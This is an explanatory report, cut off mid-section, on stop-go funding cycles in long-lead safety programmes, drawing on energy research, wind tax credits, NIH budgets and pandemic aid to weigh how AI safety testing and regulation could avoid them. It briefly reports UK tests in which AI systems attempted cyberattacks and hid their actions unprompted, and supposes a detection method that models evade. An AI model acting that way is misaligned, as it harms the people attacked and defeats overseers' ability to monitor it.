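# Stop-go cycles in long-lead safety investments, and how AI safety commitments might avoid them

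## What stop-go cycles are and why long-lead safety work is exposed to them

A stop-go cycle is the repeated rapid expansion and cutback of a programme that needs steady effort to produce results. The phrase comes from British economic policy after the Second World War, when governments alternately stimulated and restrained demand. Scott and Walker's *‘Stop-go’ policy and the restriction of post-war British house-building* (2019) traces one part of that history, the curbs that governments placed on housing from the 1950s to the early 1980s.

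In safety work, the cycle usually starts with a disaster or a scare. A government hires and builds in a hurry, but when nothing further happens, attention and money move elsewhere until the next scare. Health officials call this pattern "panic and neglect", the phrase used in the World Bank's *After Ebola and Zika, Most Countries Still Not Prepared for a Pandemic* (2017). American disaster funding has followed the same pattern. Large sums arrive right after a disaster and fall abruptly once interest wanes, according to Claims Journal's *Funding Problems Threaten U.S. Disaster Preparedness* (2014), an account of a report for the Institute of Medicine.

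The damage is worst where protection is slow to build. A long-lead investment yields usable protection only after years of hiring, research or construction, and its lead time runs from the decision to build until the protection works. A town can fill sandbags in an afternoon, but a flood barrier may take twenty years. If the town worries about floods for only five years after each one, it can still stock sandbags but may well never finish a barrier. Much of AI safety work, meaning the research, testing and regulation that aim to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, is more like the barrier.

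### Risk, perceived risk and money

Actual risk is how likely a harm is and how bad it would be, perceived risk is how dangerous decision-makers and the public think it is, and spending is the money they put into preventing it. The three sometimes rise and fall together, as people often assume, but any one of them can change without the others. For example, strain on an earthquake fault keeps building through the quiet decades between earthquakes, even as people in a nearby city forget the last one.

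Late 2026 is a "go" phase, at least in Britain, where perceptions of the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, have changed quickly. When Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced it in November 2023 (as the AI Safety Institute), critics said that it might slow innovation or duplicate what companies already did. Less than three years later, Eastern Eye, a British newspaper, reported a different tone in the debate, after tests in which AI systems had attempted cyberattacks and hidden their actions without instructions to do so. Perceptions changed at least partly because of this kind of evidence. Funding has moved in the same direction. EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026) describes an October plan that divides that sum among four programmes, including cyber defence.

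Public protection can also weaken while funding holds steady, so tracking budgets alone can miss the loss. In the 2026 financial year, the US Congress kept funding for the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main federal public health agency, at about $9.1 billion, almost the same as the previous year. By May 2026 the agency had some 3,600 fewer staff than in late 2024, a fall of roughly 28 percent, according to Trust for America's Health's *Chronic Underinvestment and Recent Disruptions Have Weakened U.S. Public Health System* (2026).

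A more familiar problem is the funding cliff, a sudden fall in money when a temporary increase ends. Congress allotted more than $800 billion to support the states' responses to covid-19, and local health departments grew their staff by about 19 percent between 2019 and 2022. Truthout's *As Covid Emergency Funding Sunsets, Public Health Faces Budget Cuts and Layoffs* reports that the emergency grants then ran out and state governments cut the budgets that fund those departments. The grants had an end date from the start, so the money could run out without anyone deciding that the posts were useless.

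### A four-year build and a two-year alarm

Suppose a testing institute takes four years to build at full funding, adds a quarter of its capacity each year, and is useless until complete. Suppose also that each alarm brings two years of funding, followed by four quiet years over which the institute loses half the capacity it has built up.

| Year | Event | Capacity in place |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | First alarm; building starts | None |
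| 2 | Concern fades; the government cuts the programme | One half |
| 6 | Second alarm; building restarts | One quarter |
| 8 | Concern fades again; second cut | Three quarters |
| 12 | Third alarm; building restarts | Three eighths |

By year 8, the government has spent four full years' worth of construction funding, enough to build the whole institute, but it has no working institute. Steady funding at the full annual budget would have finished the job in year 4. Steady funding at half that budget would have finished it by year 8 for the same total cost.

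Nor does patience help. The peaks in this example run one half, three quarters, seven eighths, fifteen sixteenths, and so on, always short of the whole. In general, if each alarm adds a share *b* of the full capacity and each stop destroys a fraction *d* of what exists, then each peak follows from the one before it:

next peak = (1 − *d*) × last peak + *b*

The peaks climb towards *b*/*d*, so the programme is finished only if *b* is larger than *d*. If *b* is one half, a stop that destroys half is just enough to keep the institute incomplete for ever. If a stop destroys only a quarter, funding from the third alarm completes the institute a little over thirteen years after the start, but this takes about 5.4 years of full funding instead of four.

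The harm from a stop therefore depends heavily on how much know-how it destroys, and the evidence on this is mixed. Economists have tried to measure something similar, "organizational forgetting", which is a firm's loss of know-how gained through practice. David and Brachet, in *On the Determinants of Organizational Forgetting*, used data on ambulance companies to separate the effect of individuals' skills going rusty from that of experienced people leaving, and found that the effect of people leaving was twice as large. But Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, used archive records of American wartime ship production, a standard case in this literature, and found much lower rates of forgetting than earlier studies had reported.

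Neither result settles the value of *d* for a safety programme, because ambulance crews and shipyards do fairly repeatable work and a budget stop is harsher than ordinary turnover. But David and Brachet's finding suggests that the loss depends heavily on whether people leave. Dismissals and hiring freezes make people leave, so a cut that falls on experienced staff may do much more harm than one of the same size that falls on equipment or travel.

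Economists use the term "adjustment costs" for what a programme loses by changing size quickly, through recruitment, training, dismissals and broken projects. Both growth and cuts cause these costs. A body that doubles in a year hires in haste and takes its best people off their work to train the newcomers. One way to limit the costs is to protect a core capacity, meaning the minimum staff, tools and legal powers from which a programme can expand in time. If the government in the example had paid to keep the half-built institute intact through the quiet years, it would have finished the institute in year 8, after the second alarm.

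The table shows no protection from a stop-go programme, which is too harsh, because a half-built institute can usually test some models and so may give partial protection at a high price. The example also assumes that capacity grows as fast after the second alarm as after the first, which is too optimistic, because people learn to expect the next stop. Scott and Walker found that British house-builders held back from expanding in upturns because they correctly foresaw that new restrictions might arrive before their houses were ready to sell. Michelle Taylor, Baltimore's health commissioner, told Trust for America's Health that local health leaders likewise no longer assume that a sum in a funding document will stay there. An engineer thinking of leaving a company for a government testing post must weigh much the same risk. If the last expansion ended in dismissals, the institute will probably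 have to pay more for fewer recruits in the next one.

This explains the interest in commitment devices, which are arrangements that make later abandonment difficult, slow or visible. A multi-year settlement is a budget agreed for several years at once, though a government can still reopen it. With an advance appropriation, a legislature grants money now for use in later years. A trigger is a condition fixed in advance that sets off a stated change in spending or rules. For example, a test result might oblige a government to hire more testing staff. All of these devices can protect a bad programme as firmly as a good one, and they reduce option value, the benefit of being able to decide later, when more is known.

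### Harmful cycles, justified cuts and steady underfunding

In a harmful stop-go cycle, funding falls because attention has moved elsewhere, while the best estimate of the danger stays roughly the same, and the same government later pays again for what it discarded. Budgets also fall for good reasons, so a cut alone is not evidence of such a cycle. The danger may have turned out smaller than people feared, another body may now do the work better, or the method may have failed. If an institute spends two years on a way of detecting dangerous behaviour in AI models and then finds that the models can easily evade it, it should stop funding the method, regardless of the adjustment costs already sunk. A cut can be right even when the danger has not changed, because money is short and something else has become more urgent.

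Steady underfunding differs from a stop-go cycle because the budget may hardly change from year to year and still be too small every year. Trust for America's Health says this of American public health, which received about 3 percent of the country's $5.3 trillion of health spending in 2024. The group campaigns for larger public health budgets, and a small share does not prove underfunding. The two problems can occur together. A 1974 Bank of England analysis, cited by Scott and Walker, found that restrictions on British housing had both exaggerated the cycle and kept building below demand throughout it. Those years left builders with less land in reserve and the country with fewer building workers and less capacity to make materials, so supply responded poorly when demand rose.

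Stop-go cycles need different remedies from steady underfunding or justified cuts. Smoothing funding does nothing for a programme that is too small every year, and a commitment device may even keep it too small. If the danger really has receded, the same device wastes money.

It is hard to tell at the time whether a quiet year reflects safety or luck. A reasonable first step is to ask those who propose a cut what they have learned about the danger or the programme since they approved the programme. The absence of incidents is weak evidence of safety when the harm is rare and severe, but better evidence when a real danger would have caused frequent incidents by now.

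### Three kinds of AI safety work, and what each loses first

The three main kinds of AI safety work are research programmes, testing infrastructure and regulatory capacity. They have different lead times, but a stop does not damage them in order of lead time.

A research programme consists of researchers, computing power, models to study, and questions to pursue over years, such as how to train a model to reliably do what its developers intend or how to read its inner workings. Such programmes are slow to build because experienced researchers are few, newcomers learn largely by working beside them, and many lines of work fail before one succeeds. When funding stops, staff are the first to go. AI companies compete for the same people, and a good researcher with six months of funding left will start looking for another job well before it runs out. Researchers who leave take unwritten knowledge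 with them, such as which experiments failed and why, which results are fragile, and how to get an awkward piece of code to run. Published papers and shared software remain, but a new team may need a long time to use them well.

Testing infrastructure is used to find out what a model can do and how it might go wrong, ideally before the public can use it. The AI Security Institute lists more than 100 technical staff, £66 million a year, priority access to over £1.5 billion worth of public computing resources, and access to leading models before release. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the institute warned that tests run on small computing budgets can understate a model's cyberattack capabilities, and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive". The software would survive a funding cut better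 than the rest. The institute's testing framework, Inspect, is open source and several other national institutes already use it, so it would outlast a cut in London for a while, though somebody would have to keep updating it for new models.

Access to models is probably the part most easily lost. The institute has no legal power to make companies share their models and depends on their goodwill (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, 2026). In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from the British testers until US agencies had reviewed them. The stated aim was to make sure that American systems were secure first (Deccan Chronicle, *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers*, 2026). Kelly (*OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, 2026) counted this as the second time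 in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. The administration then changed its mind (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, 2026), and access returned after 17 days.

The request took no money from the institute and the interruption was short, but it shows how quickly a testing programme can lose access to models. A budget stop would threaten that access more slowly. Companies share unreleased models with testers who can handle them securely and report back in time to be useful, and an institute that has lost its specialists can do neither. Cavanaugh and Camilleri call the technical staff the institute's most critical asset, and a plan for a year of low funding should probably protect them first.

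Regulatory capacity is the power to make developers do things, and the people and procedures needed to use it. The power comes from laws that let officials demand information, inspect, order changes or impose penalties. Using it takes detailed rules, lawyers, and inspectors who understand the technology. The steps come mostly in sequence. A legislature has to pass the law, a regulator has to write the rules and hire staff, and companies may then challenge the first decisions in court. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that even the narrow step of letting the British institute compel access would take legislation.

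The effect of a stop on regulatory work depends on when it comes. Before a law passes, a stop can prevent the legal authority from being created, since a bill that loses its sponsors' attention can lapse and the next attempt may have to start again. After the law passes, that authority is the most durable asset, because a statute normally stays in force when the budget falls. The regulator loses the ability to use it sooner, as inspectors leave and rules written for one generation of models go unrevised for the next. It may then keep all its powers but lack the people to open a case. Authority that rests only on an executive order or a voluntary agreement lacks the durability of a statute, and a new government can end it in a day.

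## Estimating what interruptions and surges cost: energy and science funding

A programme with too little money and a programme whose money comes and goes may both end up with little to show for it. To tell the two problems apart, imagine the same total spread evenly over the same years:

cost of swings = output of the same money spent steadily − actual output

cost of low funding = output of an adequate steady budget − output of the same money spent steadily

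In the example of the testing institute, the entire loss came from the swings. Losses are harder to estimate in real cases because nobody can observe how a steady programme would have gone. Researchers have to use a stand-in, such as another technology or another laboratory, and their estimates depend heavily on whether it is a fair comparison.

### Energy research after the oil shocks

The 1973 oil embargo quadrupled oil prices, and many governments responded by spending heavily on energy research. Margolis and Kammen (1999), in *Underinvestment*, added up what the US government and American companies spent on such research from 1976 to 1996, in constant dollars. They also counted energy patents by searching patent titles for words such as "coal" or "solar" alongside others such as "power" or "turbine".

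| | Start | Peak | Low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy research spending | $7.6 billion (1976) | $11.9 billion (1979) | $4.3 billion (1996) |
| Energy patents | 102 (1976) | 228 (1981) | 54 (1994) |

Over the same two decades, total American research spending roughly doubled and patents of all kinds rose from about 70,000 to 110,000 a year, so the slump was specific to energy. Margolis and Kammen concluded that the cutbacks significantly reduced innovation.

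The correlation does not prove this, because the price of oil could have driven both series. When oil is expensive, governments have more reason to fund research and inventors have more reason to patent a better solar panel, even without a grant; both incentives weaken when oil is cheap. Similarly, oil and gas companies cut $3.5 billion from their research budgets after the oil price fell in 2014, according to the IEA's *Declining energy research budgets are a cause for concern* (2017). Patents also peaked only two years after spending, whereas Popp (2015), in *Using Scientific Publications to Evaluate Government R&D Spending*, found lags of up to ten years between the first funding of energy research and the resulting publications. Some development work produces results sooner, but the 1979 budget probably explains only part of the 1981 peak.

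Even if research money did cause the patents, the figures would mostly show the effect of the amount of money rather than of the swings in it. The country obtained about 13 patents per billion dollars at the start of the cycle and about the same at the end (dividing 1994 patents by 1996 spending). Lasting damage from the swings should have lowered that rate, but the patent count is too crude to rule out such damage because it weights trivial and important patents equally.

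Funding also recovered more slowly than it does in a typical stop-go cycle. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, reports that its members' public budgets for energy research have only recently returned to their 1981 peak, while their total research spending has nearly tripled. This looks more like four decades of low funding than a series of swings.

### Does steadiness matter beyond the amount?

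Liang and Fiorino (2013) tried to separate the two effects in *The Implications of Policy Stability for Renewable Energy Innovation*, using federal research spending and patent applications in solar, wind, hydropower, geothermal energy and bioenergy from 1974 to 2009. Comparing five technologies is more informative than using one national total, because all five faced the same oil price in any given year while their budgets could move differently.

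Chicago Policy Review's *Short-Circuiting* describes how Liang and Fiorino measured instability by how far each year's budget strayed from a moving average of spending over several years. They then estimated how patent applications varied with the amount of spending and its stability, controlling for electricity prices, electricity consumption and other policies. An extra million dollars was associated with about 0.1 percent more patents. Stability had an effect of less than 0.1 percent in the short term, but in the long term each year of stability was associated with over 20 percent more patents. Over the longer time frames, the amount no longer helped explain patenting once the model included stability.

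The direction of this result is plausible, but the 20 percent figure is not reliable enough to use in budget calculations. Compounded over ten years, it would imply a sixfold rise in patents from steady funding alone. Causation may also run the other way, since Congress is more likely to leave a budget alone when the technology is doing well.

Schuelke-Leech (2014), in *Volatility in federal funding of energy R&D*, examined American budgets from 2000 to 2012 and found large swings both in broad categories, such as coal and nuclear power, and in specific areas, such as carbon capture and the reprocessing of nuclear waste. The paper does not measure how these swings affected the research. Still, an estimate based on total funding alone will miss some of the damage, because an expert in carbon capture cannot easily switch to nuclear waste when one budget falls and the other rises.

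Popp, by contrast, found little evidence that funding surges were wasteful. If they were, each extra million dollars should yield fewer papers as budgets rise. Popp found that a million dollars led to one or two more publications, with no sign of diminishing returns in their number and only a small fall in how often other researchers cited them. In a presentation for the US National Academies, Popp concluded that adjustment costs were "of little concern" at the current level of public energy research. A likely reason is that energy research was small relative to the supply of chemists, physicists and engineers who could move into it. Adjustment costs may be higher in a field that needs scarcer skills, and the finding does not cover the effects of stopping funding.

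### The lapses of the wind tax credit

The US production tax credit reduces a wind farm owner's taxes for every unit of electricity the farm generates in its first ten years. Congress created the credit in 1992 with an expiry date, and for many years renewed it only a year or two at a time, often late. It lapsed in 1999 and again at the end of 2001 and 2003, and the Center for Progressive Reform lists 2012 among several times it nearly lapsed.

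Construction rose and fell with these dates. Developers installed roughly 1,700 megawatts in 2001, 400 in 2002, 1,700 in 2003, 400 in 2004 and 2,400 in 2005. DeSmog's *Uncertainty Over Tax Credits Causing Turmoil In Renewable Energy Sector* (2014) reports that they installed 13,128 megawatts in 2012. In 2013 they installed only about 1,100.

These drops overstate the damage because developers rush to finish before a deadline. Completing a wind farm in December instead of the following March lowers the next year's total, but the country still gets the wind farm. Developers added an average of about 1,050 megawatts a year from 2001 to 2004, and a steady industry might have built about as much. The cost of the swings comes more from hiring and dismissing crews, idle equipment, and factories that never get built than from lost capacity.

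Job losses can come before the lapse. In late 2013, eleven state governors told Congress that some 5,000 people had lost their jobs in the previous year because renewal was uncertain, according to Global Issues' *U.S. Wind Industry Buffeted by Uncertainty* (2013). The governors wanted a longer extension, so the number deserves some caution. But 2012 was also the year those 13,128 megawatts were installed. Suppliers presumably had few orders for the following year and began cutting jobs while crews were still putting up turbines.

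When Congress renewed the credit late, it usually did so retroactively, so wind farms built during a lapse still received it. Developers stopped building during lapses anyway, which Barradale, in *Impact of Policy Uncertainty on Renewable Energy Investment*, attributes to the long-term contracts under which most wind farms sold their power to utilities. Suppose wind power costs 5 cents per kilowatt-hour to produce and the credit is worth 2 cents.

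- If the credit is certain, the developer can sell at 3 cents, and the two sides sign at that price.
- If the credit has gone for good, the developer needs 5 cents. A utility that values the power at 5 cents or more will sign.
- If renewal is uncertain, the developer still needs 5 cents, because lenders assume that the credit will not return. The utility refuses to pay more than 3, because if Congress does renew the credit, the developer will pocket the extra 2. The utility waits, and nobody builds.

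In this argument, the uncertainty stops projects that would have gone ahead even without the credit. Barradale has some direct evidence for this from early 2005, when renewal was in doubt. One utility asked bidders for prices with and without the credit, and the two differed by exactly the value of the credit. A contract containing both prices would break the deadlock, but utilities avoided such contracts, partly because they did not want Congress to learn what they would pay without the credit.

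Barradale goes further and calls the swings unrelated to the underlying economics of wind, which is too strong. In Barradale's 2006 survey of people who had attended wind energy conferences, respondents thought on average that only a third of projects would survive if the credit were permanently abolished. Fewer than one in ten of those invited replied, and most respondents had an interest in the credit. Even so, abolition would have hurt the industry badly. The bargaining problem explains why a lapse could stop even projects that would have survived abolition.

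### The doubling of the NIH budget

Between 1998 and 2003, the US government roughly doubled the budget of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, from about $14 billion to $27 billion. Growth then stopped almost immediately, and by 2007 inflation had reduced the budget's real value by about 11 percent. Freeman and Van Reenen (2009), in *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?*, write that this undid much of the increase. By their own figures, though, the doubling had raised real spending by 66 percent, so the 2007 budget was still nearly 50 percent higher in real terms than the 1998 budget. The problems that followed therefore came mostly from the rapid growth and sudden stop rather than from the level of funding.

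Freeman and Van Reenen explain the trouble with a model that economists use for investment in factories. With δ as the share of scientists who leave each year:

scientists this year = new recruits + (1 − δ) × scientists last year

Suppose a field has 1,000 scientists and 5 percent leave each year. It needs 50 recruits a year to stay the same size. If the government wants 1,500 scientists within five years, the field must recruit 150 people in the first year and 170 in the fifth. In the sixth year it needs only 75. Openings fall by more than half even though the budget stays at its peak, and the people who began training during the boom compete for fewer jobs.

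Fast growth is also disruptive in itself. The economists Freeman and Van Reenen assume that disruption rises more than proportionately with the speed of growth, so that opening five laboratories at once is more than five times as disruptive as opening one. If disruption rises with the square of yearly growth, adding 100 scientists a year for five years causes twice as much disruption as adding 50 a year for ten. But the slower path gives up 1,250 scientist-years of work over the decade, which could matter a great deal if the problem is urgent. In their essay *Be Careful What You Wish For* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2008), Freeman and Van Reenen accept that a sharp increase is sometimes the better choice.

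The doubling went largely as the model predicts. Laboratories took on many more postdocs (researchers in temporary posts after their doctorates), while the number of scientists leading laboratories barely changed. When growth stopped, the R01, the NIH's standard grant, became much harder to win. The totals and ratios below come from Freeman and Van Reenen's figures for first-time and previously funded applicants.

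| R01 and equivalent grants | 1998 | 2003 | 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | 20,483 | 24,702 | 29,221 |
| Awards | 6,266 | 7,450 | 6,061 |
| Applications per award | 3.3 | 3.3 | 4.8 |
| Success rate, first-time applicants | 21.3% | 20.5% | 14.7% |
| Success rate, previously funded applicants | 35.0% | 35.1% | 23.6% |

The NIH made fewer of these awards in 2006 than in 1998, even though it had about twice as much cash. This was partly because it maintained the size of each award. Scientists responded by applying more often. Each extra proposal took weeks to write and further time to review, but budgets don't list this work as a cost of the slowdown.

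Freeman and Van Reenen found little clear evidence that the doubling produced more science. American biomedical publications grew steadily, without a jump, and the field's share of all American science papers did not rise between 1995 and 2005. They admit that nobody knows what would have happened without the doubling. The data also stop only two years after the doubling ended. If the ten-year lags that Popp found in energy research apply to medicine, much of the benefit would have come later.

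### What a late grant does to a laboratory's staff

The cleanest estimate of the cost of an interruption comes from grants that stopped and then resumed. *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps* (Tham, Staudt and colleagues, 2024) studied laboratories whose R01 grants the NIH renewed, some on time and some after a gap of more than 30 days. It used university payment records to identify who worked in each laboratory, and earnings and tax records to track what happened to them afterwards.

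Tham and colleagues used difference-in-differences, comparing the change in job outcomes at interrupted laboratories with the change at uninterrupted ones. This removes any constant difference between the two groups, such as one having more experienced staff. Since both groups eventually kept their grants, it also comes close to separating the effect of an interruption from that of losing funding. The main weakness is that whatever delayed a renewal may also have affected job outcomes. For example, if a laboratory was already in decline and submitted a weak application, its staff might have left even without the interruption.

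In laboratories with a single R01 grant, an interruption raised the probability that a staff member was not working in the United States by 3 percentage points, or 40 percent, which implies a rise from about 7.5 to 10.5 percent. About half of this additional group appear to have left the country permanently, and they became 90 percent less likely to publish in a given year. Among people still working in the United States, those from interrupted laboratories earned about 20 percent less.

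Tham and colleagues found no such effect in laboratories with several grants, presumably because a laboratory head can pay a salary from another grant for a few months. The same funding gap can therefore be harmless in one laboratory and end careers in another, so an average cost per interruption is a poor estimate for any single case.

### The American grant terminations of 2025 and 2026

The NIH began cancelling grants in bulk in early 2025. Changed political priorities caused the cuts, rather than fading alarm, but they are still evidence of what a sudden stop does. In *How the 2025 NIH grant terminations varied by researchers' demographic groups*, Oliveira, Huang and colleagues (2026) counted 2,291 grants terminated between February and August 2025. These grants were worth $5.08 billion, of which the NIH withdrew $2.45 billion.

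Researchers had already spent roughly half of the money. Oliveira and colleagues report that the grants had produced more than 14,000 publications, so they go too far in calling the spent half "probably squandered". They estimate the lost economic output at about $6.3 billion by multiplying the withdrawn sum by a general estimate of what each NIH dollar generates. The calculation assumes that the cancelled projects were as good as the average one and that nobody restored the money, and they themselves call the result a benchmark.

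By August 2026, court orders and settlements had helped restore about 4,550 of nearly 5,800 disrupted grants, according to The Wall Street Journal (2026), though universities were still missing more than $500 million. By then they had dismissed staff and cancelled projects. Sean Eddy, a computational biologist at Harvard, lost almost the entire laboratory team and told Riddle (2026) that the laboratory would not return even if its funding did. In Michigan Public's *Researchers say the Trump administration is finding new ways to punish science* (2026), Eddy, who was 60, estimated the setback at a decade and hoped that a younger scientist might take over, but Harvard had stopped hiring.

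Surveys suggest that many other laboratories lost people. Chemistry World's *US researchers are advising students not to enter academia* cites a Boston Globe poll of 367 NIH-funded researchers in Massachusetts. A third had laid off workers, and more than one in six had lost researchers to institutions abroad. People who have suffered are more likely to answer such surveys, so the true shares are probably lower. Worry is an even weaker measure of the damage. In *The Early Career Astrobiology Workforce Under Strain Survey Evidence from 2025-2026* (2026), 93.6 percent of respondents were concerned about their science careers, but many of them may stay.

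The NIH's total budget held steady throughout. Congress rejected a proposed 40 percent cut for 2026 and passed a small increase, as *Implications of year 1 Trump Administration policies for Americans' lung health* notes. The NIH distributed the money differently, however. *Critical Shortfall in NIH Support for Medical Physics Research* examined grants to members of the American medical physicists' association. Their total funding hardly changed between the 2024 and 2025 financial years, but new awards and competitive renewals fell by 51 percent. Existing projects received 10 percent more, largely because the NIH extended them for several years at once. Such extensions add to the year's spending without starting new work.

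The shortage of new grants continued into 2026. A Washington Post analysis carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) found that, halfway through the financial year, the number of competitive NIH grants was less than half that of a year earlier. The NIH told The Wall Street Journal that by the end of July it was ahead of the previous year in both awards and money. If so, the shortfall was mostly a delay. Tham and colleagues' results suggest that a delay of several months does little harm to a laboratory with other grants, but a single-grant laboratory may permanently lose some of its staff.

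### Stops that did little lasting harm

Some cuts end projects that should have ended. In 1980, Congress created the Synthetic Fuels Corporation to turn coal and oil shale into substitutes for imported oil. It abolished the corporation in 1986, after oil had become too cheap for these fuels to compete. Continuing to pay for them just to keep funding steady would have wasted money. The OECD likewise attributes part of the fall in energy research to fading confidence in near-term fusion power. That was new information about the research, and it justified at least some of the cut.

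The US health department defends its changes on similar grounds, saying it is moving money to the most meritorious science. One could test this by checking whether expert reviewers had scored the cancelled grants lower than those that survived. Oliveira and colleagues did not have the data to judge whether the cancelled projects would have produced less than others.

Some fields also recover quickly. Wind installations returned to their earlier level within about a year of each renewal in the early 2000s, and Barradale suggests that the industry restarted faster as it gained experience. Wind became the largest source of renewable electricity in the United States by 2019. Solar power did even better, with the cost of a large installation falling from about $106 per watt in 1976 to $0.69 in 2024, even though public spending on energy research stayed below its 1981 level for decades.

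Research in one country can partly make up for a stop in another. Between 1980 and 1995, Germany and Britain cut their research on energy conservation by more than 80 percent, while Japan at least doubled its research, according to Margolis and Kammen. Solar panels and wind turbines suit this kind of recovery because companies in many countries make them, and a firm can buy a design that someone else has kept improving. This kind of recovery isn't possible when only one team knows how to do the work.

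### How to cost an interruption

The first step in estimating the cost of a past or proposed stop is to choose a comparison. A temporary stop is compared with spending the same total steadily, and a permanent cut with what the money achieves elsewhere.

Next, list what the programme lost because of the stop and sort the losses by whether they can be recovered.

| Loss | Can it be recovered? | Data to collect |
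|---|---|---|
| Delay to ongoing work | Mostly, unless the result was needed by a fixed date | Planned and actual completion dates |
| Idle equipment and closed facilities | Usually, at a price | Running costs during the stop, cost of restarting |
| Time spent on extra applications | No, but it ends when funding settles | Applications per award, hours per application |
| Experienced staff | Partly; some return, and others never do | Who left, their role, where they were one and two years later |
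| Work tied to a moment | No | Trials stopped midway, tests missed |
| New entrants who choose another career | Rarely | Applicants per post before and after |

Work that must be done at a particular time is easy to overlook when estimating the effects of an interruption. If doctors stop treating patients halfway through a clinical trial, more money later cannot always rescue the results. Similarly, if a company releases an AI model while safety testing is interrupted, testers can examine it later, but the public will already be using it.

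A cost estimate should count only the departures that the stop caused, because some staff leave every year anyway. Tham and colleagues' estimate implies that, per 1,000 people in single-grant laboratories, about 30 more were without a job in the United States, of whom about 15 appear to have left the country for good. The cost of permanent losses is the number of people lost times the cost of recruiting and training a replacement, plus the value of the work that nobody does in the meantime. A researcher who moves to another laboratory to do the same work is a loss to the first laboratory but may not be a loss to science as a whole.

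An estimate of what a stop cost should exclude money that had already produced results, and it should not add a general multiplier for economic benefits, which would count some losses twice. It should then subtract what the stop saved, including the cost of weak projects that would otherwise have continued. The savings can exceed the losses, in which case the cut was worth making.

The estimate should be a range, because the number of people who leave permanently matters most and is usually the least certain figure. Good Science Project's *The Value of Stability in Scientific Funding* describes Tham and colleagues' paper as apparently the first detailed look at what happens to staff when a grant is late, even though the NIH has funded laboratories for generations. A programme can make its own estimate much better by recording who works on what, which funding source pays each salary, how many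 new projects begin each year, and the total budget. It needs to keep these records from the start, because it is often too late to find out where people went once they have left. It also needs the same records for a similar group whose funding continues.

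## Finding out why support fades when no disaster comes

The right remedy for a stop-go cycle depends on why support fades. Regular reminders may keep a programme going if people forget the danger, but they will do little if voters remember it and still give politicians no credit for preventing it. Research on floods, epidemics and malaria points to four causes: attention moves to other problems, memories fade, voters reward relief more than prevention, and successful prevention removes the evidence that it was needed.

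Pandemic preparedness is a useful case for telling these apart because it has been through several cycles. It consists of the laboratories, disease surveillance, trained staff and plans that a country needs before an outbreak begins.

### Health aid after SARS, Ebola and covid-19

SARS, a new coronavirus, killed nearly 800 people in 2002 and 2003. In 2005, member countries of the World Health Organization (WHO) agreed to stricter International Health Regulations, which require every country to be able to detect and report dangerous outbreaks. Most countries missed the 2012 deadline for building that ability.

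The Ebola epidemic that began in West Africa in 2014 brought more money. *Global investments in pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* quotes estimates that international spending on preparing for and responding to epidemics rose from $0.18 billion in 2013 to $1.01 billion in 2015. By 2017 it had fallen by about half, to $0.48 billion, still more than double the 2013 level. Some of that fall was to be expected, because part of the 2015 spending went to fighting Ebola and was no longer needed once the epidemic ended.

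Covid-19 produced a much larger surge, most of it emergency spending. From 1990 to 2021, donors gave an estimated $6.5 billion for pandemic preparedness, less than 1% of health aid, according to Think Global Health, a website of the Council on Foreign Relations. An expert panel set up by the G20 group of large economies then asked donors for an extra $15 billion a year for five years, more than twice as much each year as they had given in those 32 years combined.

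Health aid has since fallen steeply. The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation estimated the total at $39.1 billion in 2025, less than half the 2021 peak, and forecast $36.2 billion for 2030 (Devpolicy's *New and important research findings about global health financing* (2025)). The 2025 total was 21 percent lower than the year before, and Think Global Health (2025) attributes most of the drop to a 67 percent cut in American funding. The OECD's *latest 2026 ODA projections reveal aid for health is further at risk* (2026), which covers only aid that rich countries give directly to other countries, projects a fall of 29 to 46 percent between 2024 and 2026, to a level last seen in 2008.

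These totals cover all health aid, of which preparedness is a small part. But low-income countries get almost 80 percent of their preparedness money from outside, so they have little to replace it with. The OECD projects cuts of 46.6 percent in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and 53.5 percent in Uganda, both of which had an active Ebola outbreak in June 2026.

"Panic and neglect" describes the years after 2015 better than it describes the latest cuts. The absence of disease can't explain a cut made during an Ebola outbreak. Donor governments, especially the United States, decided to spend less on aid in general, and a better memory of past epidemics might not have changed their minds.

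### Attention moves on

The American economist Anthony Downs described how public attention rises and falls in five stages, a pattern he called the "issue-attention cycle," in his essay on environmental policy, *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972).

1. Pre-problem: the problem exists, and may be at its worst, but only some experts and interest groups are alarmed.
2. Alarmed discovery: a dramatic event frightens the public, which is also confident that society can solve the problem quickly.
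3. Realising the cost: people learn that a solution would be expensive and would disturb arrangements that many of them benefit from.
4. Gradual decline: some people lose heart, others avoid the subject because it threatens them, and others get bored. Usually a newer problem is now causing alarm.
5. Post-problem: the issue attracts only occasional interest, but the institutions created at the height of concern almost always survive.

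In the third stage, people who learn the price of a solution may reasonably decide that they don't want it, so support can fade for reasons other than lost interest. A programme that promises quick results for little money is likely to lose these people later, so programmes should state their full cost and lead time at the start.

Competition from newer problems is easier to see in budgets. According to Think Global Health, aid for reproductive and maternal health was 7.5 percent lower in 2020 and 2021 than in the two years before covid-19, even though total health aid rose. Mothers and babies had not become safer, but competition for money may explain only part of the drop, because the pandemic also made ordinary health projects harder to run.

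Downs expected the cycle mainly for problems that most people do not suffer from, that result from arrangements benefiting a majority or a powerful minority, and that are not exciting to watch. In a year without a disaster, AI safety fits this description fairly well. Few people can point to a serious harm they have suffered, many people and companies benefit from the products, and safety tests are dull to watch.

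The essay relies on examples rather than measurements, and one of those examples now looks weaker. Downs cited the Office of Economic Opportunity, created for the US government's "War on Poverty", as an institution that outlived public interest. Congress replaced it in 1975 and abolished its successor in 1981, though some of the office's programmes, such as the Head Start preschools, still exist. Creating an institution while attention is high probably improves a programme's chances of lasting but doesn't guarantee that it will.

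### Memory decays

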